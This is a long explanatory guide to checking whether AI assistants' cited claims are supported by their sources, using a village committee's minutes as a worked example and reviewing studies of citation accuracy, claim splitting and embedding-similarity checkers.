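A reader who clicks a link and glances at the headline would usually be satisfied, even when the page doesn't contain the fact. When the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, though nearly all its links still opened on relevant pages. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts from different sources as the number of sources grows, which would be the heating error on a larger scale.

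The method may overstate the failures somewhat. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the citation may not have been intended to cover. The language model that judged support also counted uncertain cases as failures.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found a much lower rate of unsupported claims in the short answers that Google places above its search results. The study split 7,491 answers into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these didn't appear in the pages, but 2.7% of all claims contradicted a cited page. One answer stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while its sources described a flight that loops around the Moon without entering orbit.

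The two audits aren't directly comparable. Google's answers are far shorter than research reports, and the audits used different tests. Xu and colleagues passed a claim if any page cited in the answer supported it. Onweller and colleagues checked each claim against the particular page cited for it, as a reader does when opening one link. Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of the sources had little to do with whether they supported the claims, so a citation to a respected source doesn't replace reading the page. Neither audit covered assistants that answer from private records, such as minutes, where the error rate could be higher or lower.

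### The test of legal research tools

Legal research tools are closer to a community's assistant, because they search a curated collection and their users need exact references. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had made similar claims. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three products from the two companies. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in advance, so they couldn't choose questions based on the tools' answers. Eighty were general research questions, 70 were about particular courts or changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts and 22 were built on a false premise. The team ran them between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand.

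An answer failed if it contained a false statement or wrongly presented a source as supporting a claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | False or wrongly sourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 failed on 43% of questions when it worked without a legal database. Having a database evidently helped, although Ask Practical Law AI made fewer errors partly because it left most questions without a complete answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for mistakes. The researchers had also instructed GPT-4, "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", and a line like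 this in a prompt can change how confident an assistant sounds without changing the information it has.

Many of the errors were close to the truth. In a case about the virtual world *Second Life*, the court recounted that Linden, the company behind it, had announced it would recognise users' intellectual property. Westlaw's tool got the case, subject and wording right, but reported that the court had recognised it. Lexis+ AI described a rule as current law and cited the case that had overturned it. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read and understand the source to find them.

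These rates are for the tools as they were in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation of its product soon after the test, so LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution. The kinds of error are still a useful guide to what readers should look for.

### Citations added after the claim

Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the tool wrote the statement first, then added citations in a second pass and left out cases marked as bad law. If so, the claims most likely to be false would be the ones without a link to check.

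An assistant that adds citations after writing an answer looks for a record that fits each sentence. For the heating answer, the best fit is Record B, so a member who followed the citation would find a real record that contradicts the answer. Anyone tracing the error would be directed to Record B instead of Record A, where the wrong vote came from.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make it. For example, a model might answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a passage that happens to agree. That citation would be correct but unfaithful.

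To look for this, they used Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model first answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then added a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different document and asked again. The phrase on its own gave no information, so if the model cited the altered document, it was probably matching words.

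When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was a random one, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The two higher figures are weaker evidence of unfaithful citation than they look, because a relevant document may have partly supported the statement before it was altered, and the model had the added phrase in its input when it wrote the answer. The 57% also comes from a test that used planted text on one 2024 model, so it doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

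When the assistant added a citation matters little to a reader checking whether the committee voted 7 to 4. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing during writing with citing afterwards and found a trade-off between how much of an answer carries citations and how often those citations are correct, so citing afterwards is not always the worse design. Faithfulness, meaning whether the cited record is the one the model actually used, matters more to an operator tracing a fault.

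### Whether readers open the sources

The best argument for citations is that they make claims easier to check. Even a badly chosen link lets the member find the error with one click, instead of searching years of minutes for the heating vote.

Most readers don't click on references. In the user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates of any system tested. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems whose references were less accurate. Readers who do click may not read carefully. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that people with more trust in generative AI clicked on its results sooner and spent less time on them.

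Some people check an answer by judging whether its sources are reliable, but a reliable source may not contain the claim it is cited for. Doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described judging answers this way, and the references gave them a sense of security.

Checking citations seems to remove unearned trust. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) gave some participants answers with randomly chosen citations. Those who checked the citations rated their trust in the answers at 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. The checked group included only 193 answers, and people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it.

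An operator can make checking easier by showing the cited passage beside the answer. The program should copy that text from the database, because a model asked for a quotation can invent one.

### How to check a cited claim

Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes. Checking an entry in the minutes of a village hall meeting should take less time.

1. Open the cited record itself. A summary or quotation written by the assistant may repeat its mistake.
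2. Find the sentence that is supposed to support the claim. If there isn't one, treat the claim as unsupported, even if the record is about the right subject.
3. Compare the subject, the number and the date with those in the claim, one at a time. A program can do part of this automatically, but a person can do it without one.
4. Compare the link between them: who did what, to what, and whether the record gives one thing as the cause of another. This step would catch the *Second Life* error, where the names and the action were right but the wrong party had acted.

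If the member opened Record B, they would find that the heating, June 2021 and £14,800 all match. Someone in a hurry might stop there, so it is best to start with the detail that prompted the question. Here that was the vote, which is recorded as 6 to 5.

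## Dividing an answer into claims and deciding what counts as support

With Record B open, the member can check the whole heating answer in under a minute. A program that checks every answer may have to check several paragraphs about several decisions, so most verification layers begin by splitting the answer into claims. They rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, search the records for evidence and judge whether the evidence supports the claim. Splitting can hide an error, because it may separate two details that are each true but false in combination.

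### FActScore and the single fact

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern for this method. They wanted to grade biographies that language models had written, and found whole sentences too coarse a unit. A sentence from ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They therefore split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and calculated

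FActScore = atomic facts that the source supports ÷ all atomic facts.

A model drafted the list of facts, people corrected it, and other people checked each fact against Wikipedia. This cost $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages about each fact and asks a language model whether the fact is true. The best automatic scores came within two percentage points of the human ones. But these scores are averages, so a fact wrongly marked true cancels out one wrongly marked false. The researchers warn that the method is less reliable on individual facts, which a verification layer needs to judge correctly.

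The score also rests on three assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Wikipedia biographies roughly fit these assumptions, but minutes often don't. Records A and B overlap heavily, and the member cared about the vote far more than the price. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same two steps and assumptions, but other researchers have been correcting those assumptions since 2023.

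### How splitting hides the heating error

The assistant told the member, "In June 2021 the committee voted 7 to 4 to replace the hall heating for £14,800." A program might split this into two claims:

- In June 2021 the committee voted to replace the hall heating for £14,800.
- The committee voted 7 to 4.

Record B supports the first claim and Record A supports the second. Both pass, and the false answer gets a FActScore of 100%.

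A little logic shows what went wrong. Let D(e) mean that vote e took place in June 2021 and approved the heating for £14,800, and let V(e) mean that vote e passed by 7 to 4. The answer claims that one vote fits both descriptions:

there is an e such that D(e) and V(e).

After the split, the checker tests a weaker statement:

there is an e such that D(e), and there is an e such that V(e).

The heating vote fits D and the roof vote fits V, so the weaker statement is true even though the answer is false. A better checker wouldn't help, because the current one's two verdicts are already correct.

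Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, measured how often models make this kind of mistake with people who share a name. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is a swimmer's and the death year is an American football figure's, so Wikipedia supports each date, but not for the same person. The researchers changed the score so that it checks all the facts a reader would take to be about one person against a single person's page. Human graders applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models.

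| Model | Facts checked separately | Facts checked against one person's page |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on the old metric but lower on the new one. It was good at copying sentences from the passages, which earns credit when each fact is scored separately, but it was worse at distinguishing people with the same name. The names were ambiguous by design, so the gap would be smaller for ordinary biographies, though minutes are closer to the ambiguous case.

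Grouping details by person wouldn't fix the heating answer, because the same committee took both votes about the same hall. A checker that accepts any evidence about the committee can still use Record A, so it has to group details by event.

### Making each claim readable alone

A split can also leave a claim too vague to check. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of a sentence calling a man named Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies. If the claim is shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about a John Miller who designs buildings can support it.

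Their own splitting method, Claimify, adds missing context in brackets. It might turn the second heating claim into "The committee voted 7 to 4 [to replace the hall heating in June 2021]", which Record A no longer supports. If the context doesn't settle what a sentence means, Claimify leaves the sentence out. That avoids checking the wrong claim, but an operator should show the sentence as unchecked rather than passed.

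To measure how much missing context matters, the researchers took claims from four splitting methods, added as much context as they could, and searched the web separately for the short and full versions. Depending on the method and the search engine, 11.5% to 13.5% of claims got a different verdict with the context restored. More than half of these passed in the short version and failed in the full one. In another 7.0% to 9.8% of cases, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short one didn't support the full one, as with the two Millers. GPT-4o gave the verdicts, and the claims came from answers by Microsoft's Copilot, so the rates for an archive of minutes could be quite different.

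The same study found that a splitter can also lose an error by leaving out the detail that contains it. Claims from one method, VeriScore, almost always followed from the original sentence but covered only 56.1% of the checkable details. Claimify covered 87.6%. If a splitter drops "7 to 4", no later step will flag it. An operator can test for this by checking twenty answers and counting the names, numbers and dates missing from the list of claims.

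Responding by splitting claims ever more finely would be a mistake, because there is no natural place to stop and each split is another chance to lose a connection between parts of the answer. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into two claims, but one of those could be divided again until it yields "California exists".

### Whole paragraphs hide errors too

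The alternative is to give the checker the whole answer. Suppose the assistant writes a paragraph on the heating decision with nine details, eight of which match Record B. A checker that gives one verdict on the whole paragraph can easily pass it despite the error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports, from an analysis of its system's mistakes, that when a statement with several parts was not split, evidence for some of the parts was often enough for it to pass.

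Neither approach handles the order of events well. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had a model retell each with the events in a different order. Every event still happened, but the story was false. In the minutes, this would be like reporting that the hall ceiling became damp after the roof repair, when the damp was the reason for it. Given a true summary and a reordered one, FActScore scored the true one higher 50.45% of the time, about the same as chance. GPT-4o mini, reading the whole text, chose correctly 64.23% of the time. A larger model would probably do better now, but FActScore's result has little to do with model size, since separate facts don't contain their order. Their own method checks the order of events as well as the facts, and beat the earlier splitting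 methods by more than 8%.

Leaving short claims whole seems to work best when the evidence is already supplied. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compared three ways of splitting such claims with no splitting, using F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed errors and false alarms. With the larger of two models, unsplit claims scored 86.2 and the three splitting methods scored 81.1 to 85.9. With the smaller model, unsplit claims scored 87.6 and the splitting methods 81.5 to 83.5. Splitting made the checker too strict, because wrongly rejecting one piece meant rejecting the whole claim. However, the test supplied the right evidence, and a checking layer that has to search for it may benefit from smaller, more specific queries. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) similarly concludes that splitting helps when each piece comes with its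 own evidence and reliable verdicts, and otherwise can make no difference or do harm.

TriQua itself keeps a core fact together with its qualifiers, such as the time and place, and marks which part is wrong. The heating answer would have a core (the committee voted to replace the heating) and three qualifiers (June 2021, £14,800 and 7 to 4). The way of dividing it determines the score:

| Division of the heating answer | Pieces | Supported pieces | Score |
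|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate facts | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| A core with three qualifiers | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| One whole claim | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Partial credit is fair for comparing models. In TriQua's tests, it came closer to human scores than all-or-nothing marking did. But it is a poor way to decide whether an assistant's claim passes. The member asked how close the vote was, and a score of 75% would hide that the assistant got that wrong. An operator can use the qualifiers to show where the error is and still fail the claim.

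### One event, one record

These failures suggest that a claim should keep together the details that identify an event, and that one record should support the whole link between the event and each detail. For a committee decision, the identifying details are usually who decided, what they decided and when. The vote and the price stay attached to that decision. A sentence about two decisions should be split into two claims.

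The rule allows using more than one record. If the July minutes state that the heating approved on 11 June cost £15,200, they can support a claim about the final cost, because they mention both the decision and the cost. Record A can't support a claim about the heating vote, because it doesn't mention the heating.

*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes how to apply the same idea during the search. Its system breaks a claim into questions such as who, when and how, finds a piece of text for each, and then scores every piece again against the full claim. Both "7 to 4" and "6 to 5" look like good answers to "how close was the vote?", but the text from Record B should score higher against the full claim about the heating.

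Place and date need particular care because an answer often sounds complete without them. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that several models gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. In a village archive, a hire charge might apply only to the main hall, or only until the next annual meeting.

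### Five verdicts

A checker that can only pass or fail a claim groups very different problems together. Five verdicts cover most cases.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A record gives or implies every detail | In June 2021 the committee voted 6 to 5 to replace the heating. |
| Contradicted | A record of the same event conflicts with a detail | In June 2021 the committee voted 7 to 4 to replace the heating. |
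| Absent | No record mentions the event | In 2020 the committee voted to build a swimming pool. |
| Partly supported | A record supports some details and is silent on the rest | In June 2021 the committee voted to replace the heating because the boiler had failed. |
| Arguable | Careful readers could disagree about the wording or the records | The committee narrowly approved the roof repair. |

By the definition this guide has used so far, only the first verdict counts as supported. An arguable claim still needs a person to settle it. In the arguable example, someone has to judge whether 7 to 4 is narrow, because more searching can't answer that.

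The scheme resembles the labels in *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 660 summaries in which people marked every unsupported passage. Its labels are consistent, questionable, benign and unwanted. Text is questionable if people may reasonably disagree about it, and benign if the source doesn't support it but common knowledge or logic does and a reader would accept it. Unwanted text is intrinsic if the source contradicts it, and extrinsic if it is untrue and the source doesn't mention or imply it. The heating error would be unwanted and intrinsic.

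The label "benign" is best avoided when judging an assistant that answers from records, because annotators who apply it must rely on knowledge from outside the source and excuse the assistant for doing the same. The choice of which labels to count also affects how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten when Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted text, and joint seventh when they also counted questionable and benign text.

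The eleven annotators disagreed considerably over these labels, even though most were experts in the subject. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. After a round of discussion, alpha was 0.748 for summaries that were either consistent or unwanted, 0.679 when the researchers merged benign with consistent and kept unwanted as the other category, and 0.58 when they added questionable as a third. Before the discussion, when annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

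The collection consists of summaries chosen because automatic detectors disagreed about them, so ordinary answers should be easier to label. Freelancers who labelled facts for Min and colleagues agreed on 88% to 96% of them, though plain percentages run higher than alpha because they include agreement by chance. Either way, two committee members who label answers without a written rule will probably disagree often enough to spoil any test of the verification layer.

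### What "absent" and "supported" leave open

A claim that is absent from the records may still be true, like the 1797 date for *Pride and Prejudice*. How strongly its absence counts against it depends on whether somebody would have written the fact down. If the secretary records every vote in the minutes, and the minutes show no vote on a swimming pool, that is good evidence that there wasn't one. But few secretaries would note the make of a new boiler, so its absence from the minutes is little evidence against a claim about it.

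A verdict of "absent" can also mean that the checker looked in the wrong place. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 facts from the search assistant Perplexity that their annotators had marked as unsupported. Three of those labels were mistakes, typically because the fact wasn't on the person's own page. For example, Zamfir Arbore's page didn't mention that he had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, but the newspaper's page did. An incomplete archive will produce more of these false alarms, so the verdict should name the records searched.

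A supported claim may likewise be false, and transcription errors are only one cause. Microsoft's Copilot told a user that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford". Its source was a BBC article from 2006, according to Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025), and that article may have been correct when it was published.

A source can support a claim and still be wrong. TechBriefly (2025) describes a fabricated news report in which Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six chatbots repeated it as fact, and several cited websites that did carry the story. A year later, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked such stories. On the open web, a chatbot can often find a second source that shows the first is false. A committee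 usually has only one set of minutes for each meeting, so if the secretary typed the wrong price, the archive may contain nothing that shows the error.

### A labelling rule for two people

Two people should label the same answers separately, using only the records, and compare their work afterwards.

1. **List the events.** Write one claim for each decision or other event in the answer. Keep the date, the people, the decision and every figure together. Replace words such as "it" and "last year" with what they refer to.
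2. **Find the record of the event.** Search by what was decided, and use the date only to choose between similar decisions. Don't search by the figure you are checking. If no record mentions the event, the verdict is *absent*, and you can stop.
3. **Compare every detail with that record.** Use another record only if it names the same event. Don't use anything you remember about the meeting.
4. **Give the first verdict that fits.** If any detail conflicts with the record, the claim is *contradicted*, however many others match. If records of the event disagree with each other, or the wording allows two fair readings, it is *arguable*. If a detail is missing from the records, it is *partly supported*. Otherwise it is *supported*.
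5. **Copy out the deciding words.** Put the record and its exact words beside the verdict. If the two of you disagree, compare these before arguing about the label.

For the heating answer, both people should write down one claim, because the answer describes one decision. They find the decision to replace the heating in Record B, where everything matches except the vote. One of them may notice "7 to 4" in Record A, but that record is about the roof, so step 3 rules it out. Both write *contradicted*, with "6 to 5" from Record B beside it.

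## Checking by similarity, and why false claims that resemble true records pass

An operator automating this labelling will probably start with similarity, because the assistant's database already holds an embedding for every passage. The verification layer embeds each claim, finds the most similar record, and passes the claim if the similarity score is high enough.

This check is fast and takes little compute, and it blocks claims about swimming pools. But it also passes the heating answer, often with a higher score than it gives a correct answer in different words.

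### The formula and the rule

Cosine similarity treats each embedding as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. For embeddings a and b, each with n numbers,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|),

where |a| is the length of the arrow, √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²). The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The verification layer keeps the highest score that any record achieves and applies a threshold:

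pass the claim if the highest cos(claim, record) ≥ threshold.

*Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) extends this to whole answers. For each sentence in the answer, a program finds the most similar sentence in the retrieved passages and scores how similar the two are. The average of these scores is the answer's "groundedness". An average can hide a low-scoring sentence. If four sentences score 0.99 and a fifth, about a swimming pool, scores 0.50, the answer still averages 0.89.

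Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, looked up the default thresholds in widely used software. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building retrieval-grounded assistants, has an evaluator that accepts an answer as correct if its similarity score is at least 0.8, so a score of 0.89 would pass. In Frias's tests, that threshold accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model.

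### The heating answer in four numbers

This invented example uses embeddings with only four numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands, and no single number neatly represents a vote count. Here, the first number represents the subject, the heating decision of June 2021. The second and third represent the votes "7 to 4" and "6 to 5", and the fourth represents wording that differs from the minutes.

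| Text | Subject | "7 to 4" | "6 to 5" | Different wording | Similarity to Record B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record B | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| False answer: the committee voted 7 to 4 to replace the heating | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.990 |
| True answer: the hall will get new heating, members decided by six votes to five | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.958 |

Record B and the false answer both have length √101. Multiplying their numbers pair by pair and adding the results gives 100, so their similarity is 100 ÷ 101, or 0.990. For the true answer, the sum is 101 and the lengths are √101 and √110, so the similarity is 0.958.

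No threshold can pass the true answer and stop the false one, because the false one scores higher. A threshold of 0.95 passes both answers, 0.97 passes only the false one, and 0.995 stops both.

The subject contributes so much to the score that swapping one vote for the other barely changes it. Rewording lowers the score more. In this example, the true answer scores lower than the false one once its wording number exceeds about 1.42. If the true answer used exactly the same words as the minutes, it would score 1 and a threshold of 0.995 would work, but an ordinary text search could check an answer like that without embeddings.

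### Why trained embeddings behave this way

Engineers train an embedding model largely on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training moves the two embeddings in each pair closer together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. This suits search, because someone who asks about the heating wants passages about the heating, and a model can find nearly all of them even if its embeddings don't capture how anyone voted.

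The tests that rank embedding models mostly reward the same ability. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that seven of the eight kinds of task in MTEB, a standard benchmark, use similarity between embeddings, and that the usual definition of similarity rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation. An operator who picks the top-ranked model therefore learns little about how it handles a claim that gets a vote wrong.

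There is also a geometric reason. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, start from the requirement that a text's embedding should stay close to the embeddings of its main parts. Under cosine similarity, the best way to meet it is roughly to add the parts together and scale the result to a standard length:

e(x₁x₂) ≈ (e(x₁) + e(x₂)) ÷ |e(x₁) + e(x₂)|.

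A pure sum does not depend on the order of its parts. If the two votes in "The roof repair passed by 7 to 4 and the heating by 6 to 5" were exchanged, a pure sum would give both versions the same embedding and a similarity of 1. Real models keep some information about order and would score the pair a little lower. But a misattribution often changes only which facts go together, and a sum loses that information.

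Training an embedding model on near-misses can help it separate some of them, but it can also make search worse. Ralev and colleagues trained four models with added sentences that differed from a true match by a negation, an exchange of roles or a change of position. The models got better at separating negations and changes of position, but improved less clearly on exchanged roles. On collections they hadn't trained on, their retrieval scores were 8% to 9% lower in three cases and 40% lower in the fourth than after ordinary training for the same length of time. Some of the loss may have come from seeing fewer ordinary examples in that time. An operator who trains the assistant's only embedding model this way could slightly improve the checker but make the search miss Record B.

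### Tests on numbers

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions they wrote, each with two answers that differed only in a number. One question is who owns over 15% of a company, and the answers give an investor a stake of 20% or 5%. The researchers counted how often the right answer scored as more similar to the question than the wrong one. The average across all the models and 18 ways of writing the numbers was 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Models built from large language models averaged 56% and older designs 51%. On numbers with a comma, like the prices in the hall's minutes, the best model scored 53.3%.

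That test is harder than checking a record, because the model has to detect that 20 is more than 15, not only that 20 differs from 5. In a second experiment that removed this difficulty, Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 copies of a sentence about one shareholder, changing only the size of the holding, from 1 to 1,000, and measured the similarity between each copy and the next. The similarity scores clustered near 1, closer to it than the scores for the same numbers without a sentence around them.

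They tested only one embedding model and compared only neighbouring numbers, so the embeddings for £14,800 and £18,400 might be somewhat further apart. Still, most of the embedding reflected the surrounding sentence. A program that compares the digits directly avoids this problem.

### Tests on negation and swapped names

Similarity scores can also miss a negation in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) makes two small changes to a 44-word sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars. Adding "very well" to "may be available", which hardly affects the meaning, gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

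That is a single example, but Frias found the same pattern in a working product's "drift guard", which compared a rewritten instruction with the original and raised an alarm if their similarity fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that were faithful, and it passed all of them. The lowest score among the rewrites that changed the meaning was 0.832. One of them turned an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and it scored 0.9608.

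The guard did even worse on changed quantities than on negation. Given one rewrite with a changed quantity and one faithful rewrite, it rated the changed one as more suspicious only 7% to 16% of the time, compared with about 44% for negation, which is close to chance. Frias attributes the below-chance results to the guard reacting to wording. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing nearly all of its words. In Frias's collection, an instruction and its reversal shared about 72% of the distinct words across the two sentences, while an instruction and its full restatement shared about 6%.

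When Frias compared reversals and restatements that overlapped equally with the original, the results improved, and the two best of nine model set-ups ranked the reversal as less similar 79% to 90% of the time. So good embeddings do contain information about reversals, and the invented example above makes the best real models look worse than they are. But a live assistant follows the wording of the minutes more closely in some answers than in others, and the best threshold depends on how closely. It moved by 0.11 to 0.56 between closely and loosely worded pairs.

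Frias then adjusted the score for shared wording, using the main collection to set the adjustment, and tested it on two others. The adjusted score was 75% accurate on the first and 53% on the second, which came from a separate writing session. Chance would give 50%. All the collections were small, with ten pairs in each group of the main one, and a single person labelled them.

Swapped names cause the same difficulty. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, built test sentences by swapping who did what to whom. "The snake bites the tiger" means the same as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", but it shares more words with "The tiger bites the snake". The same error can occur whenever minutes name a proposer and a seconder. In the tests by Ralev and colleagues, ordinary search models scored sentences with swapped roles nearly as high as true matches.

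Comparing texts word by word doesn't necessarily help. Ralev and colleagues also tested MaxSim, a method that gives each word its own embedding and finds its best match in the other text. MaxSim ordered search results well, but it scored the near-misses as almost identical, because names that switch places still have perfect matches in the other sentence. A small model trained on the whole grid of word-to-word similarities rejected many more of the near-misses. Such a model is closer to the entailment checkers that read two texts together than to a cosine threshold.

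### Sinha's test of similarity at a fixed catch rate

A checker's accuracy depends on where the operator sets the threshold. The catch rate is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of supported claims that it flags. Flagging everything gives 100% for both. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) therefore fixed the catch rate at about 95% and measured the false alarm rate.

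Sinha gave each answer three scores, all of them higher for more suspicious answers:

- **Distance from the documents.** This is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the answer and any retrieved document.
- **Lack of entailment.** A model estimates how likely it is that a document implies each sentence of the answer. The score is 1 minus the result for the worst-supported sentence.
- **Unmatched words.** This is the share of the answer's content words that have no counterpart in the documents with a similarity of at least 0.3.

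The final score is the average of the three. Sinha chose the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to give a guarantee about new ones. Suppose an operator has 599 answers known to be false. The operator sorts their scores from least to most suspicious, sets the threshold at the 30th score and flags any answer that scores at or above it. If a new false answer comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 600 positions in the ranking. It has a 30 in 600 chance of falling below the threshold, so the checker will catch it 95% of the time.

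The guarantee holds however the scores are distributed, but only if new errors resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A threshold set with errors about swimming pools carries no guarantee for errors about heating votes. The guarantee also covers only the share of errors caught. The calculation uses no true answers, so a checker can meet the guarantee even if it flags every true answer.

That is what happened on one of Sinha's four tests.

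| Test | False answers | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers taken from other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Errors in biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50.0% |
| RAGTruth | Errors in texts by six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | False answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

On Natural Questions, Sinha made the false answers by giving each document the answer to a different question in the same broad field. True answers averaged 0.110 on the suspicion score, and swapped answers averaged 0.493. A threshold of 0.474 caught 95.8% of the swapped answers and flagged no true ones. Like the swimming pool claim, these errors match nothing in the documents.

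On HaluEval, true answers scored 0.302 on average and false ones 0.332. Catching 95% of the false answers required lowering the threshold to 0.060, which flagged every true answer as well. Each of the three scores used alone produced false alarm rates of 98% to 100%. A larger embedding model from OpenAI, text-embedding-3-large, also had a false alarm rate of 100%.

Sinha calls this the "semantic illusion". A false answer keeps the subject and style of the source, so a similarity score can't reveal the wrong fact. For comparison, Sinha asked GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response in 200 of the HaluEval examples was faithful to the document. It wrongly flagged 7% of the true answers.

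### How far to trust these results

The HaluEval figures are the most striking but the least reliable. Sinha describes the errors in that collection as real ones by ChatGPT, which suggests that ChatGPT made them while trying to answer correctly. But Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explain in *HaluEval* that, to make the paired false answers, they gave ChatGPT the question, the right answer and the relevant text, and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". ChatGPT did this in two ways for each question and then selected the more plausible result. HaluEval also contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies, in which people found 977 with errors, but Sinha used the pairs.

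These false answers differ from the true ones in length and wording as well as in fact. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) leaves HaluEval out of its tests because choosing the shorter answer picks the correct one 95.9% of the time. People wrote the correct answers, which are on average 11.6 tokens shorter than ChatGPT's false ones. A simple program that checked only which words an answer used, without the question or the source, also told the two kinds apart almost perfectly. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) likewise found that the wrong answers in HaluEval tend to be longer.

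Length may explain why similarity did so badly. When Sinha lowered the target, the checker caught 80.6% of the false answers but wrongly flagged 90.2% of the true ones. Flagging 80.6% of answers at random would have raised fewer false alarms. Many of the correct answers are a word or two long, such as "Conservative" for a question about a politician's party. A single word probably has a low similarity to a whole paragraph even when it is right, whereas a false answer in a full sentence repeats more of the paragraph's subject. If so, part of the 100% reflects how embeddings represent short answers, not how they represent false ones.

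The comparison with the judge isn't quite fair either, because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, caught only 67% of the false answers, while the similarity checkers had to catch about 95%. Sinha estimates that at a 67% catch rate, similarity would still raise false alarms on about 78% of true answers. The judge was clearly better, but it still missed a third of the false answers. Two versions of the paper also report different results, and one of them gives the judge's false alarm rate as 7% in its main results and 11% in an appendix.

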